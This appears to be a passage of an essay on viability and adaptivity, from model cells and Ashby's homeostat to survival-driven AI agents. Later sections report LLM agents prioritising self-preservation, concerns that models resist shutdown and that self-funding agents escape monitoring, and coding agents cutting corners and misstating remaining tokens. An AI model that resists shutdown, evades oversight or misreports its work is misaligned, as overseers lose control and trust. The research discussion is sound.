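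Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, looks for a position between the two. She also draws on Wittgenstein, but she separates an agent's point of view from the standard by which we judge its interactions. The standard comes from a self-maintaining system that the interaction belongs to, which need not be the agent itself. A worker bee's foraging, for instance, might be good or bad by the standard of its hive. The standard can therefore lie outside the individual, and the individual need not understand it. Critics who insist on correction by others would still find this account incomplete.

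Heras-Escribano and colleagues are right that the model cell does not follow rules as a pupil or a smoker can. But it can move towards or away from what would save it, by a standard that its own chemistry sets, and it can recover after going the wrong way. Someone who would rather keep the word "norm" for social life can call the field a measure of what the cell needs to survive. The calculations would stay the same, but the model would then not support the further claim that the cell evaluates its own situation.

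## Whether the system must sense its own limits

The swimming cell in the previous section dies without A, but it steers by food. It survives because more food usually leads to more A. Food is therefore a proxy, a quantity the cell responds to instead of the one its survival depends on. Many real bacteria may steer this way too. If a system must sense its own limits to pass the third check, which tests for monitoring, then the cell and any bacteria that steer this way fail it.

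### What the glider cannot sense

Beer and colleagues raised this problem after deriving the limits of the glider. They read Di Paolo as claiming that organisms sense their viability limits and change in response. But the glider cannot sense the outer layer of squares that helps determine whether it survives the next step. Beer and colleagues therefore distinguish access to the variables that matter from access to the boundary itself. For example, a patient may notice that her fever is rising without knowing what temperature would kill her.

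On the strong reading of Di Paolo, an adaptive system has to detect its viability boundary. It is hard to see how any system could do that, because the boundary is a fact about what would destroy the system, and a sensor can respond only to something present, such as heat or a shortage of sugar.

Di Paolo's definition requires less, since the system only has to distinguish tendencies. The cell that bursts above 57°C can do this even if nothing inside it corresponds to the number 57. The definition also requires the system to respond once it is close enough to the boundary, but the cell can do so without sensing where the boundary is. Only the experimenter needs the figure of 57, to judge whether the response came in time.

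The glider is not a counterexample to this weaker reading, because nobody has shown that it steers away from surroundings that would destroy it. It seems to have limits but no adaptivity, and Di Paolo's theory allows for such systems.

### A protocell without a regulator

Beer and colleagues also cite earlier work on a simulated protocell, a simplified forerunner of a living cell. In *Ontogeny and adaptivity in a model protocell* (2015), Agmon, Gates and Beer disturbed the protocell, recorded the resulting configuration and then disturbed it again, repeating this to build a network of its possible life histories. They used the network to study how the protocell moves between configurations, how its shape changes and how the role of its environment varies.

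They defined viability as the protocell's expected lifespan from a given configuration. A change of configuration is locally adaptive if it raises that expected lifespan. Global adaptivity concerns whether expected lifespan tends to rise over a longer stretch of the protocell's life. Suppose a disturbance cuts the expected lifespan from 20 units of time to 10, but leaves the protocell in a configuration that usually leads to one with a lifespan of 50. The change is locally bad but part of a globally good history.

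Agmon, Gates and Beer then traced a minimal adaptive change to processes spread across the protocell and found no explicit regulatory mechanism. A system can therefore become more viable without sensing a limit or having a part that does the regulating.

This is weaker than adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense. The measure compares expected lifespans before and after a change, so a chance disturbance that lengthened the protocell's expected lifespan would score as well as a response to danger. The protocell would still have to pass the third check, which requires it to respond differently in the same configuration depending on whether its prospects were improving or getting worse.

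Bich and colleagues would not call the change regulation in any case, because they require regulation to involve a separate subsystem. *Modelling the prebiotic origins of regulation and agency in evolving protocell ecologies* suggests what the purpose of such a subsystem might be. In that model, catalysts and transporter molecules take in and process nutrients, and a second level of control adjusts how they work. The protocells need this second level because their environment varies rapidly and they have too many possible responses to it. A protocell with only a few responses might manage without it.

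### Steering by metabolism

A cell can also steer by its own metabolism, without detecting either the boundary or the food. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals), simulated bacteria that do this. Each bacterium uses a source of energy and a source of material to make a catalyst that speeds up its own production. The bacterium's chance of tumbling rises with the amount of catalyst. A well-fed bacterium tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a hungry one tumbles less and wanders until it comes across somewhere better.

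In one experiment, Egbert and colleagues spread 100 bacteria evenly over a square arena and put a different food in each of two corners. The bacteria gathered in both. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that stopped the bacteria from using one of the foods. The concentration of that food in its corner stayed the same, but the bacteria no longer stayed there, though they still gathered in the other corner. In another experiment, the bacteria moved away from a toxin although they had nothing to detect it with. The toxin interfered with their metabolism, so they tumbled less and drifted off.

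Egbert and colleagues contrast these bacteria with ones that respond directly to chemicals outside them. For the second kind, they relied on experiments with real bacteria rather than simulations. In 1969, the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolize and ignores some that it metabolizes extensively. He also described mutants that no longer approached certain attractants but could still use them as food. These results suggest that the cells were responding to chemicals that fitted their receptors, whether or not they could use those chemicals as food.

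Adler found that *E. coli* ignores glycerol, which it can use as food, but later researchers saw it swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations. *E. coli* can also follow chemicals after losing most of its usual signalling pathway. It may therefore steer both through its receptors and through its metabolism.

Steering by metabolism has an advantage when chemicals interact. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are each poisonous alone but make an excellent food together. A bacterium that steers by its metabolism would approach the mixture and avoid either compound on its own, even if none of its ancestors had encountered the compounds. A bacterium that relied on receptors would have to evolve special machinery to do the same.

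The researchers present the model as a proof of concept. They chose its constants by hand and said that someone should still test how much the results depend on them. The bacteria also respond to how much catalyst they have, not to whether the amount is rising or falling, so a bacterium with plenty of catalyst that was losing it quickly would at first stay where it was.

### Levels and tendencies

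Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared a response to the level of a metabolic product with a response to its rate of change. His model cell resembles the one in the previous section, except that it bursts if A rises too high. Without this limit, a cell would do best simply by growing as fast as it could. Egbert grants that few modern bacteria, if any, die of overfeeding, but McShaffrey and colleagues point out that too much of a common chemical can kill a cell as surely as too little.

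Egbert gave the cell four ways of controlling its food supply:

- It raises food when food is below a target and lowers it when food is above the target.
- It raises food when A is below a target and lowers it when A is above the target.
- It raises food when A is falling and lowers it when A is rising.
- It switches between responding to food and responding to the rate of change of A.

He searched for the settings that made each of these work best, but each of the first three still let the cell die from some starting states it could have survived. The switch kept the cell alive from more starting states than any of them did.

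In the previous section's example, A = 5, F = 1.0, and A is falling at a rate of 1.875. A cell with Egbert's best target, A = 4, would cut its food supply because A is above the target, whereas a cell that responded to the rate of change would correctly raise its food supply. But responding only to the rate can also fail. If the cell bursts at A = 8 and A is rising by 0.1 per unit of time, the danger is much closer at A = 7.9 than at A = 3, yet a cell that responds only to the rate would do the same thing in both cases.

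Di Paolo's definition mentions both the direction in which a system is heading and how close it is to the boundary, and these failures suggest that both matter. They do not suggest that a cell should ignore its surroundings. The most successful behaviour combined the rate of change of A with the level of food, which is an outside proxy. (It also had six adjustable settings where the others had two, so some of its success may have come from its greater flexibility.)

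### When the cell itself changes

A proxy can stop working because the organism has changed, even if its surroundings have not. Egbert and Pérez-Mercader (2016), in *Adapting to Adaptations*, tested this with the chemical equation from the previous section. They counted the cell as viable while A was between 0 and 8 and compared two ways of controlling its food supply. One cell kept food at 1.2, which suited its metabolism. The other raised food when A was below 4 and lowered it when A was above 4.

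They then halved the rate at which the cell turns food into A, as a mutation might. The growth term in the equation drops from 0.5FA² to 0.25FA², and the least food on which any cell can survive doubles, from about 1.1 to about 2.2. The first cell still keeps food at 1.2 and dies, whatever state it starts from. The second cell finds itself short of A and raises its food. At A = 4, decay and the backward reaction balance growth when:

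0.25 × F × 4² = 0.075 × 4³ + 4

This gives F = 2.2, twice the level at which the cell settled before the change. The cell therefore gets the extra food it now needs, although it cannot detect that its metabolism has changed.

The two cells already behaved differently before the mutation, so the comparison might be unfair. Egbert and Pérez-Mercader therefore added a third cell, which regulated an internal chemical instead of food. The chemical's level depended on A and on how fast A was changing, and it equaled the food level as long as the metabolism was unchanged. Under those conditions, the third cell's behavior was indistinguishable from the first's. When growth halved, the chemical stood at only half the food level, so the third cell raised food to 2.4 to bring the chemical back to 1.2. It survived where the first cell died.

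Egbert and Pérez-Mercader repeated the comparison with 729 combinations of altered reaction rates, starting each cell from 16,384 states. The two cells that responded to their internal state were much more robust, although the one that responded to food did better than the second cell in a few cases. They also tried more drastic changes, altering in 13 ways how many units of each chemical took part in the reaction. Both internal responses let the cell survive from at least some starting states in all 13 cases, compared with only 5 for the response to food.

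The researchers note that one model cannot prove the point in general. Their changes also left the limits on A where they were, so the internal targets remained good. If a mutation weakened the cell's membrane so that it burst at A = 3, a cell that regulated A toward 4 would kill itself. The level of A is a closer proxy for safety than the level of food, but it still fails if the boundary moves.

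### Proxies in simpler systems

Behaviour that responds to a system's own condition may be older than genes. Some oil droplets propel themselves through water using a chemical reaction on their surface. The reaction runs faster in alkaline water, so one side of the droplet pulls harder than the other and the droplet moves towards the alkali. It moves that way only because alkali speeds up the reaction. If acid sped it up instead and everything else stayed the same, the droplet would move towards acid.

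Some researchers call this viability-based behaviour and think it could have helped life to begin. A chemical system that moved to wherever its own reactions ran best would not have needed conditions in one place to stay suitable for long. The researchers do not claim that oil droplets were among our ancestors. They also admit that such behaviour responds only to present conditions, so it can lead a system towards something that will later destroy it.

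A droplet doesn't produce itself, so on Di Paolo's account it has no point of view, however well it steers. Its movement also can't be separated from the reaction it helps sustain, so an experimenter who blocked this response would stop the reaction too, and couldn't use the fourth check to find out whether the response saved it.

Some theorists have compared three minimal systems to work out what a proxy must have to qualify. One is Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, whose chemistry sets its norms but does not produce its swimming.

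Another system consists of metal beads in a dish of oil under 26,000 volts. The beads gather into a branching tree that mends itself when damaged and moves towards electric charge. These movements tend to make the system dissipate energy faster, which helps the tree last. However, they depend heavily on the voltage, oil and dish that the experimenters supply, so it is doubtful whether the tree directs its own behaviour.

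The remaining system is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system that the anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed. Its molecules speed up one another's production and make a by-product that assembles into a shell that keeps them together. The autogen can rebuild itself after damage, and the constraints that hold it together are its own. But it doesn't seem able to respond to finer differences between better and worse conditions.

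The theorists conclude that a system can follow a norm by following a proxy if doing so roughly matches what the system needs to survive, and if the system's self-maintaining processes direct this behavior. This seems a reasonable compromise because, as the example of radiation shows, no organism can sense everything that might kill it, so a stricter rule would exclude every organism.

The second condition is harder to establish. A bacterium that steered as in the classical account might fail it, because its metabolism would not affect the signal. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that any causally relevant effect of the norm-setting processes on behaviour might be enough. The bacteria that Egbert and colleagues simulated in 2010 meet this standard, because the product of their metabolism controls their tumbling. Experimenters can look for such an effect in real cells.

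### Separating the proxy from the condition

The way to do this is to break the usual link between the proxy and the condition it stands for, and see which one behaviour follows. For a bacterium that swims towards sugar, the proxy is the sugar outside and the condition is the state of its metabolism. An experimenter can separate them in several ways:

| Change | If behaviour follows the sugar | If behaviour follows the metabolism |
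|---|---|---|
| Replace the sugar with a chemical that fits the same receptor but gives no energy | The cell swims towards the substitute | The cell ignores the substitute |
| Leave the sugar in place but stop the cell from using it | The cell still swims towards the sugar | The cell stops swimming towards the sugar |
| Leave the sugar in place and supply plenty of another food everywhere | The cell still swims towards the sugar | The cell stops pursuing the sugar |

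Trying more than one of these changes is best, because each has its own weaknesses. A chemical that blocks metabolism might also damage the flagella, so the cell would stop swimming towards sugar whatever it was responding to. The experimenter should check that it still swims towards other foods, as the bacteria described in the first section did. Large reserves might also sustain a cell for a while after the block, so the experimenter has to wait until its metabolism has slowed.

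If behaviour follows the proxy, the cell does not register its own condition, at least in these tests. It may still be adaptive wherever the proxy is reliable, as temperature was in the hot spring. In the 2016 model, the cell that kept its food at 1.2 would pass before the mutation and fail after it.

If behaviour follows the condition, the cell registers something about itself, either a level or a tendency, and the third check can show which. Cells that behave the same whether a metabolic product is rising or falling respond only to its level, like the bacteria in the 2010 model. They may do well enough if the level is usually falling when it is low, but they will respond late to a sudden decline from a high level.

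Behaviour may also follow both. A bacterium might swim towards the useless substitute, but less strongly than towards real sugar, and stop swimming towards either when it has plenty of other food. That would suggest two routes to the flagella, as in *E. coli*, and the experimenter could disable one at a time to see what each contributes. If behaviour follows neither, the cell is probably responding to something that usually accompanies both, such as acidity or oxygen, which the experimenter could vary separately next.

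Experimenters can test a coding agent in the same way by giving it a false count of its remaining tokens. In each case, the result shows which quantity the system responds to and how far its surroundings or its own workings can change before that quantity becomes unreliable.

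## Robots and software agents given conditions for survival

Engineers have long built machines that keep some quantity, such as temperature, energy or money, within limits. They choose both the quantity and what happens when it leaves its range. In some machines a switch moves and the machine keeps running, while in others the program ends. Only machines whose program ends can reach a viability boundary, however well the others regulate their quantity.

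### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat in the late 1940s to test his theory of adaptation. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the others a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre, and this current turns their magnets. Each connection has settings for the direction and strength of this effect. With some settings, the magnets come to rest in the centre and return there after a push. With others, each swing increases the next, and the magnets move away from the centre faster and faster.

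The machine can also change its own settings. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and starts a rotary switch with 25 positions. Each position gives the connections a different set of values, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back within the limit. With one switch for each of its four units, the machine has 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of settings.

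In one demonstration, Ashby fed a single unit's output back into itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable until the switches reached settings that suited the fibre. When he removed the fibre, those settings no longer worked.

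In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connected the autopilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trigger switches that changed the homeostat's settings until it reached one that levelled the plane.

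This counts as regulation because the machine's response brings the magnets back by changing how its parts affect one another. If an experimenter disconnected the switches, an unstable homeostat would stay unstable. The switches also act on the magnets from a second level, as Bich and colleagues require of regulation. But unlike a cell, which makes its own regulators, the homeostat does not make its switches.

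The homeostat does less well on monitoring. The relay responds to a magnet's position but not to its direction of movement, so a magnet at 46 degrees triggers it whether the magnet is moving outward or returning. If the magnet is returning, the switch might discard a setting that was working.

The homeostat's 45-degree limit is a trigger that Ashby set, with no lethal limit beyond it, so it is not a viability boundary. Ashby argued that an animal's triggers must lie between its normal state and its lethal limits, or it would die before it could respond. His example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When an experimenter released coloured particles over one, it bent aside, then briefly reversed the current that carries food to its mouth, then shrank into the tube. When none of this worked, it broke loose and swam away. All its triggers came early enough for it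 to escape.

This is partly why a random search suits the machine. If one setting in ten were stable, the machine would need about ten attempts on average, and it could take as long as necessary to make them. An overheating animal might die before it found a stable setting.

### A robot that recovers from inverted vision

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot that moves towards lights. An artificial neural network controls the robot. If a neuron's activity goes outside its bounds, the neuron's connections start to change.

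Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce the networks. He selected robots that approached a series of lights over a long period while keeping their neurons within bounds. He then swapped left and right in their vision, a change they had never experienced during evolution. A robot that turned left for a light on its left would now see that light on its right and turn right, away from it.

At first the robots could no longer approach the lights. In most cases, this failure also drove their neurons out of bounds, and the connections began to change. After long periods of failure, the robots adapted to inverted vision and approached the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. Di Paolo called the results promising but preliminary.

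The robots recover without any signal that they are failing to reach the lights. Evolution selected for both approaching lights and keeping neural activity within bounds, so the second became a proxy for the first. But if a robot's neurons stay within bounds after the inversion, the changes to its connections that might correct its steering don't start. A network might also settle within bounds while the robot is still away from the lights. Freezing the connections after the inversion would show how much of the recovery depends on changes to them.

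The robot is therefore a good example of regulation, but it has no viability boundary. It does not need light to keep running, and a neuron outside its bounds does not die. Di Paolo also set these bounds when designing the robot.

Di Paolo has not claimed that such robots are autonomous in the way living things are. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, argue that a robot's goals belong to its designer as long as the designer fully specifies what the robot is. They see no contradiction in trying to build a more autonomous system, but the designer would have to provide the right materials and conditions and let the system form itself. Such a system might not need a metabolism. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, returns to the experiments with inverted vision and asks whether a habit could be a self-maintaining identity of this kind.

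### Learning what the body needs

The homeostat and the light-seeking robot both change their connections until the trouble stops, and neither works out in advance which action would help. A reinforcement learner can do so because it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer normally decides what earns a reward, but Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculated the reward from the state of the learner's body.

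They describe the body by a list of variables, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set-point. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set-points overall:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the level of variable i, and hᵢ* is its set-point. The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. If an action changes the body's state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

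r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that water is the only variable, with n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the square of the water level's distance from the set-point. An animal that is 6 units short and drinks 2 units gets a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. If it were only 4 units short, the reward would be 16 − 4 = 12. If it were already at the set-point, the drink would take it 2 units too high, for a reward of 0 − 4 = −4. The same drink is therefore more rewarding when the animal is thirstier.

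*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) lists risk avoidance among the behaviours the approach produces, and the same numbers can explain why such a learner might avoid risks. For an animal that is 4 units short, gaining 2 units brings a reward of 12, but losing 2 units brings a penalty of 20. An even bet between the two therefore has an average reward of −4.

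Keramati and Gutkin proved that a learner that maximizes its total reward also minimizes its total deviation from the set-points, provided that it gives later rewards less weight. Without this discounting, the total reward depends only on where the learner starts and ends. If the reward for each step is the drop in the squared shortfall, an animal that goes from 3 units short to 2 receives 9 − 4 = 5, even if it falls to 9 units short on the way. If each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, going straight from 3 to 2 still yields 5, but going to 9 and then to 2 yields −72 + 0.9 × 77 = −2.7.

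Discounting makes the detour unattractive, but the formula contains no viability boundary. If the animal died when it was 8 units short, it could not complete the detour, yet the drive would still rise smoothly past 8. A modeller has to add a separate rule to make death possible.

This approach does better on monitoring because the learner can act before a variable has moved. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In one experiment, animals received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature faded as they learned to counteract it. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. At the same normal temperature, they acted differently depending on whether a fall was coming, which is the comparison the third check requires. They also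 stayed closer to the set-point than if they had done nothing. But the cue was a proxy, and responding to it did harm once it stopped predicting alcohol.

Researchers later proposed ways to add a viability boundary. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes a learning agent for which some changes permanently reduce its ability to act or learn. The agent has to avoid irreversible states to keep its integrity, and it also has a drive to keep its future options open. The designer can make its sensors less precise and its movements use more energy as its energy falls, so that low energy impairs the agent well before it runs out.

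*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent according to the probability that its internal state is in balance, and suggests that this probability could represent either survival or well-being. The two interpretations give different results on the second check, because an agent can survive for a long time with poor well-being.

### Robots with vulnerable bodies

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots soft bodies full of sensors, instead of the tough bodies engineers usually build, so that a robot could detect a cut or a strain and act to protect itself. They hoped that a machine whose body was at risk might come to have something like feelings.

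*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) suggests that this kind of regulation could be extended to AI models that handle both text and images, and that vulnerability could make artificial systems work better. It also cites simulated agents that helped one another only when their internal states were linked. Man has worked on such agents with Naoto Yoshida. In their simulation, each agent has its own store of energy, judges the other's condition from its expressions, and can share energy. The episode ends if the energy runs out.

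The material of a soft robot's silicone skin determines the strain at which the skin tears, whereas a programmer can set a simulated animal's minimum energy to any number. The designer still chooses the material, though, and a tear ends the robot only if something it needs to keep running depends on the skin. To test whether a finished robot monitors its approach to this limit, an experimenter could compare its responses to the same strain when the strain is rising and when it is falling.

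### An agent that has to ask for protection

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a simulated agent whose remaining life depends on what it says to others. They wanted it to meet three conditions at once:

- Embodiment: the agent has one continuing body, which affects what it can do and bears the consequences.
- Linguistic participation: the agent and its partner change each other's behaviour through words or other signs.
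- Precariousness: the agent's continued existence or capacity can fail, depends partly on what it does, and affects its later behaviour.

Chen and Chen's notion of precariousness is looser than Di Paolo and Thompson's, because it does not require processes that would run down without one another. It still excludes some systems with artificial needs. Chen and Chen mention a simulated robot whose variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity influence how it learns words. They count it as only partly precarious, because it can go on as before when these variables run low.

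The new agent's body is a single number, its health, which starts at 350 and never rises. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, and the agent chooses one of four actions. The encounter also causes about 4 units of ageing damage unless the partner protects the agent. At full health, the average damage is:

| Action | Damage if the partner protects it | Damage if not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse in silence | no chance of protection | 4 |
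| Refuse but appeal for protection | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Answer and appeal for protection | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| Answer and propose protection in return | 1.75 | 5.75 |

All damage grows as health declines and is nearly double by the end. An agent that always stayed silent would last about 61 encounters. Answering does 1.75 more damage than silence but prevents 4 if the partner protects the agent, so it beats silence only if the chance of protection is above about 44 per cent. An appeal without an answer beats silence if that chance is above about 6 per cent.

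The agent estimates these chances from its past encounters, giving more weight to those with similarly worded requests and those with the same partner. It then calculates how much life each action would probably leave it. The agent, which is not a language model, chooses one of the four actions, and another part of the program supplies a fixed sentence.

Early on, some agents dealt with partners who usually rewarded an appeal after a polite request and an offer of exchange after a businesslike request. Others dealt with partners who had the opposite habits, and learned the opposite responses. Agents survived about 1.4 encounters (5 per cent) longer when they used what they had learned about wording and partners than when they pooled all their experience. A second sample gave a similar result.

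Chen and Chen also changed the agent's health while keeping its memories the same, comparing an agent with about 50 encounters left to one with about 1. The difference in health shifted its choices by about 5 percentage points more when it could take its health into account than when it could not. The effect is small, probably because declining health increases the damage from every action in the same proportion, so health hardly affects which action is best until the agent is close to death.

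In another experiment, damage accumulated in some copies of the agent, while others had their health restored after every encounter. The right wording raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in both groups, but only the first group carried the benefit into the next encounter. The second group could not have done so, because restoring an agent's health removes any difference the encounter made. The comparison is a useful check that the simulation works as intended, but we learn nothing unexpected about precarious agents from it.

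The agent passes the second check because its run ends when its health reaches zero, although Chen and Chen chose the starting health and the rates of damage. Monitoring is harder to assess because the agent's health never rises, so we cannot compare rising health with falling health. But the agent distinguishes actions that lead to faster decline from those that lead to slower decline.

Under a strict reading of Di Paolo's definition, the agent fails the fourth check because it can only slow its approach to the boundary. Chen and Chen accept that it controls the rate of loss but cannot restore what it has lost. They add that a system that produced itself and generated its own norms would be a stronger case.

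### Language models that forage

Chen and Chen built their agent to choose actions that it predicts will prolong its life. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no such goal. They put language models in control of simulated bodies in a world modelled on Sugarscape, an older simulation in which simple agents gather sugar. Acting uses up energy, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. The agents can also send one another messages, which are added to the text that the recipient's model reads before its next move.

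All the models Masumori and Ikegami tested behaved in ways that favoured survival. Some put their own preservation first, others gave up resources to help the group, and others reproduced even when doing so left them worse off. The agents rarely ignored sources of energy or did anything pointless. The researchers think the models picked up these patterns from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive.

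If they are right, the models may be responding to a familiar kind of story as well as to the rules of the simulation. An experimenter could separate the two by changing the words and the rules independently. One version could call the energy "blue points" and keep the rule that an agent dies at zero. Another could keep the word "energy" but state that running out has no effect. An agent that hoarded energy but neglected blue points would be following the word. An agent that did the reverse would be following the rule, though it would still have learned about the rule from text.

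The experimenters decide what happens at zero, so we have to look at each simulation separately to find its boundary. Chen and Chen describe one by Mohamadi and Yavari in which four language-model agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently at zero unless others transfer power to them in time. In another, an agent that has lost its health can do nothing until somebody revives it, and the episode ends only if all the agents die. Zero health is then an inner limit for each agent, even if it is labelled death in the program. In all these simulations, a simulated body ends at the limit, not the language model that chose its actions.

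### An agent that pays for its own computing

Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source project from early 2026, uses money in place of the simulations' energy variable, which costs nothing to change. An automaton is a language-model agent that has to pay for the computing it uses. When it first runs, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and starts following an instruction from its creator. On every turn, the model receives its balance and the conversation so far, selects an action, calls a tool and receives the result. It can run programs, register web domains and make payments. A background program called the heartbeat checks the balance even when the agent is asleep.

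The balance puts the automaton in one of four tiers:

| Tier | What the automaton does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model, with a fast heartbeat |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, slows its heartbeat and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Uses a model as little as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

The tiers help with the first check by ruling out the model as the system that survives, because an automaton that runs low on money switches to a different model and carries on. The surviving system would have to be something like the wallet, the saved files and the loop that uses them. The automaton can also edit its own code, and if it does well it can set up and fund a copy with a separate wallet. An investigator would need to decide whether the copy's survival counts as the original's.

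The tiers depend on the size of the balance, not on whether it is rising or falling. Suppose two automatons each have $10, but one gains $2 a day and the other loses $2 a day. Both are in the same tier, although the second will run out of money in five days. The model might still respond to the difference, because it has access to the conversation history. An experimenter could test this by giving two copies the same balance after different histories and comparing what they do next.

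Changing tier can also merely delay running out of money. If the second automaton cut its spending from $2 a day to 50 cents and earned nothing, its $10 would last twenty days instead of five. To reverse the decline, it would have to earn more than it spent, and a cheaper model might be worse at finding work. An experimenter could test whether the tiers help by running two copies, keeping one in the normal tier while the other changed tiers, and seeing which ran out of money first.

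Conway Research advertises the automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence, but its public description gives no figures for earnings or for how long any automaton has survived. In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) wrote in February that nobody had yet verified whether the company's computing service worked at any meaningful scale. Conway's claim is best read as a statement of the project's aim. The design includes a way to monitor the balance and cut costs, but judging whether an automaton can keep its balance above zero would require its accounts.

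Those accounts would have to separate what the automaton earned from what people gave it. The software includes a command that lets the creator add money, so an automaton could depend on its creator to survive, as the kitten depends on its mother for warmth.

The developers chose the four tiers, but running an automaton would cost money anyway, because it needs computers and electricity. The developers also gave every automaton three fixed laws, the first of which forbids it to harm people and overrides all its other objectives, including survival. An automaton that ran out of money because it refused to defraud anyone would have done what its developers asked but failed to survive.

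This has not satisfied the project's critics. Christopher is uneasy about making survival the goal because some models have gone to great lengths to avoid being turned off. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. If an automaton can pay its own running costs, its creator has less reason to monitor it.

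## AI agents that track their context, budget and errors

An automaton stops when its wallet is empty. Most coding agents have no wallet because somebody else pays for their computing, but they have other limits. Their text can fill the context window, their users may cap spending, and the tools they call can fail. Engineers have studied how agents respond to all three, mainly to improve the agents' work. The results also help to test whether such agents are adaptive, although an agent can often continue after reaching one of these limits.

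### What happens as the context window fills

Suppose a coding agent with a context window of 200,000 tokens has to fix a program that charges customers twice. The agent's instructions and tool descriptions take up the first few thousand tokens, and its work gradually fills the rest. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build such systems, describes the context window as an agent's scarcest shared resource, because tool descriptions, stored memories and the model's reasoning all have to fit in the same space.

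The agent's work may get worse before the window is full. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills, though it gives no figures. The amount of text may not be the only cause. The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did as well after 150,000 tokens of unrelated filler as after none, but failed every attempt to write code from a specification after 25 exchanges about programming. The blogger made only five or ten attempts at each combination of task and condition and scored them by searching for patterns in the text, so the results are only suggestive.

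If nothing makes room, the run eventually stops. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 return an error when a request would exceed the window, whereas earlier ones silently cut the text. The same documentation sets out how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two models from 2025, learn that the limit is approaching:

1. At the start of a conversation, the model receives a line of text that gives the size of its window, such as 200,000 tokens.
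2. The model calls a tool, for example to run a test.
3. Along with the result, the model receives a line that gives the tokens used and the tokens left, such as 35,000 and 165,000.
4. The model reads this line with everything else before it writes its next step.

The model therefore does not measure its own context. Other software counts the tokens, and the model can respond to the count only as it responds to any other text. Some of the possible responses come from the model and others from the harness:

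| Response | What carries it out | Effect on the amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Skip an optional test | Model | Rises more slowly |
| Save notes to a file | Model, by calling a tool | Rises slightly |
| Write a closing summary and finish | Model | Rises slightly, then the run ends |
| Clear old tool results | Harness | Falls |
| Compaction: replace earlier text with a summary | Harness, using a summary that a model writes | Falls |
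| Reset: start again in an empty window with a handoff note | Harness, using a note that a model writes | Falls to little more than the length of the note |

Compaction keeps a run going, but it can discard information the agent will need. A summary might record that the agent fixed the login page but omit which file it changed. As Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out, it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need, so it is safer to keep the full record outside the context window.

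In *Editing as Language* (2026), the model edits its own context when the harness reminds it to. With a budget of 200,000 tokens, the first reminder would come at 140,000 and a more urgent one at 190,000. The reminders contain no numbers, so the model cannot tell from them how much room is left. It may decline the less urgent kind if it still needs everything in its context.

*ContextBudget* (2026) describes an agent that does receive numbers, and receives them early. When a tool returns a long result, the harness holds the result back and works out how much room would remain after adding it:

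remaining = (window − 1,000) − current text − new result

If the context window holds 200,000 tokens, the current text uses 170,000 and the new result would add 25,000, only 5,000 would remain. Counting only the current text would show 30,000 left. The model then chooses whether to condense earlier text before the result comes in.

### Hurrying near a limit

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently near the end of its context window. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the model began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, while giving very precise figures. Cognition called this pattern of behaviour "context anxiety", a name that does not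 imply that the model feels anything.

Cognition worked around the problem by switching on a mode with a window of a million tokens but capping the agent's use at 200,000, and the agent stopped hurrying. After using 150,000 tokens, the model would have had 850,000 left by the window's stated size but only 50,000 under Cognition's cap. It behaved according to the stated size. Cognition had improved the agent's work by making the model's information about its limit less accurate, so the harness had to track the real limit.

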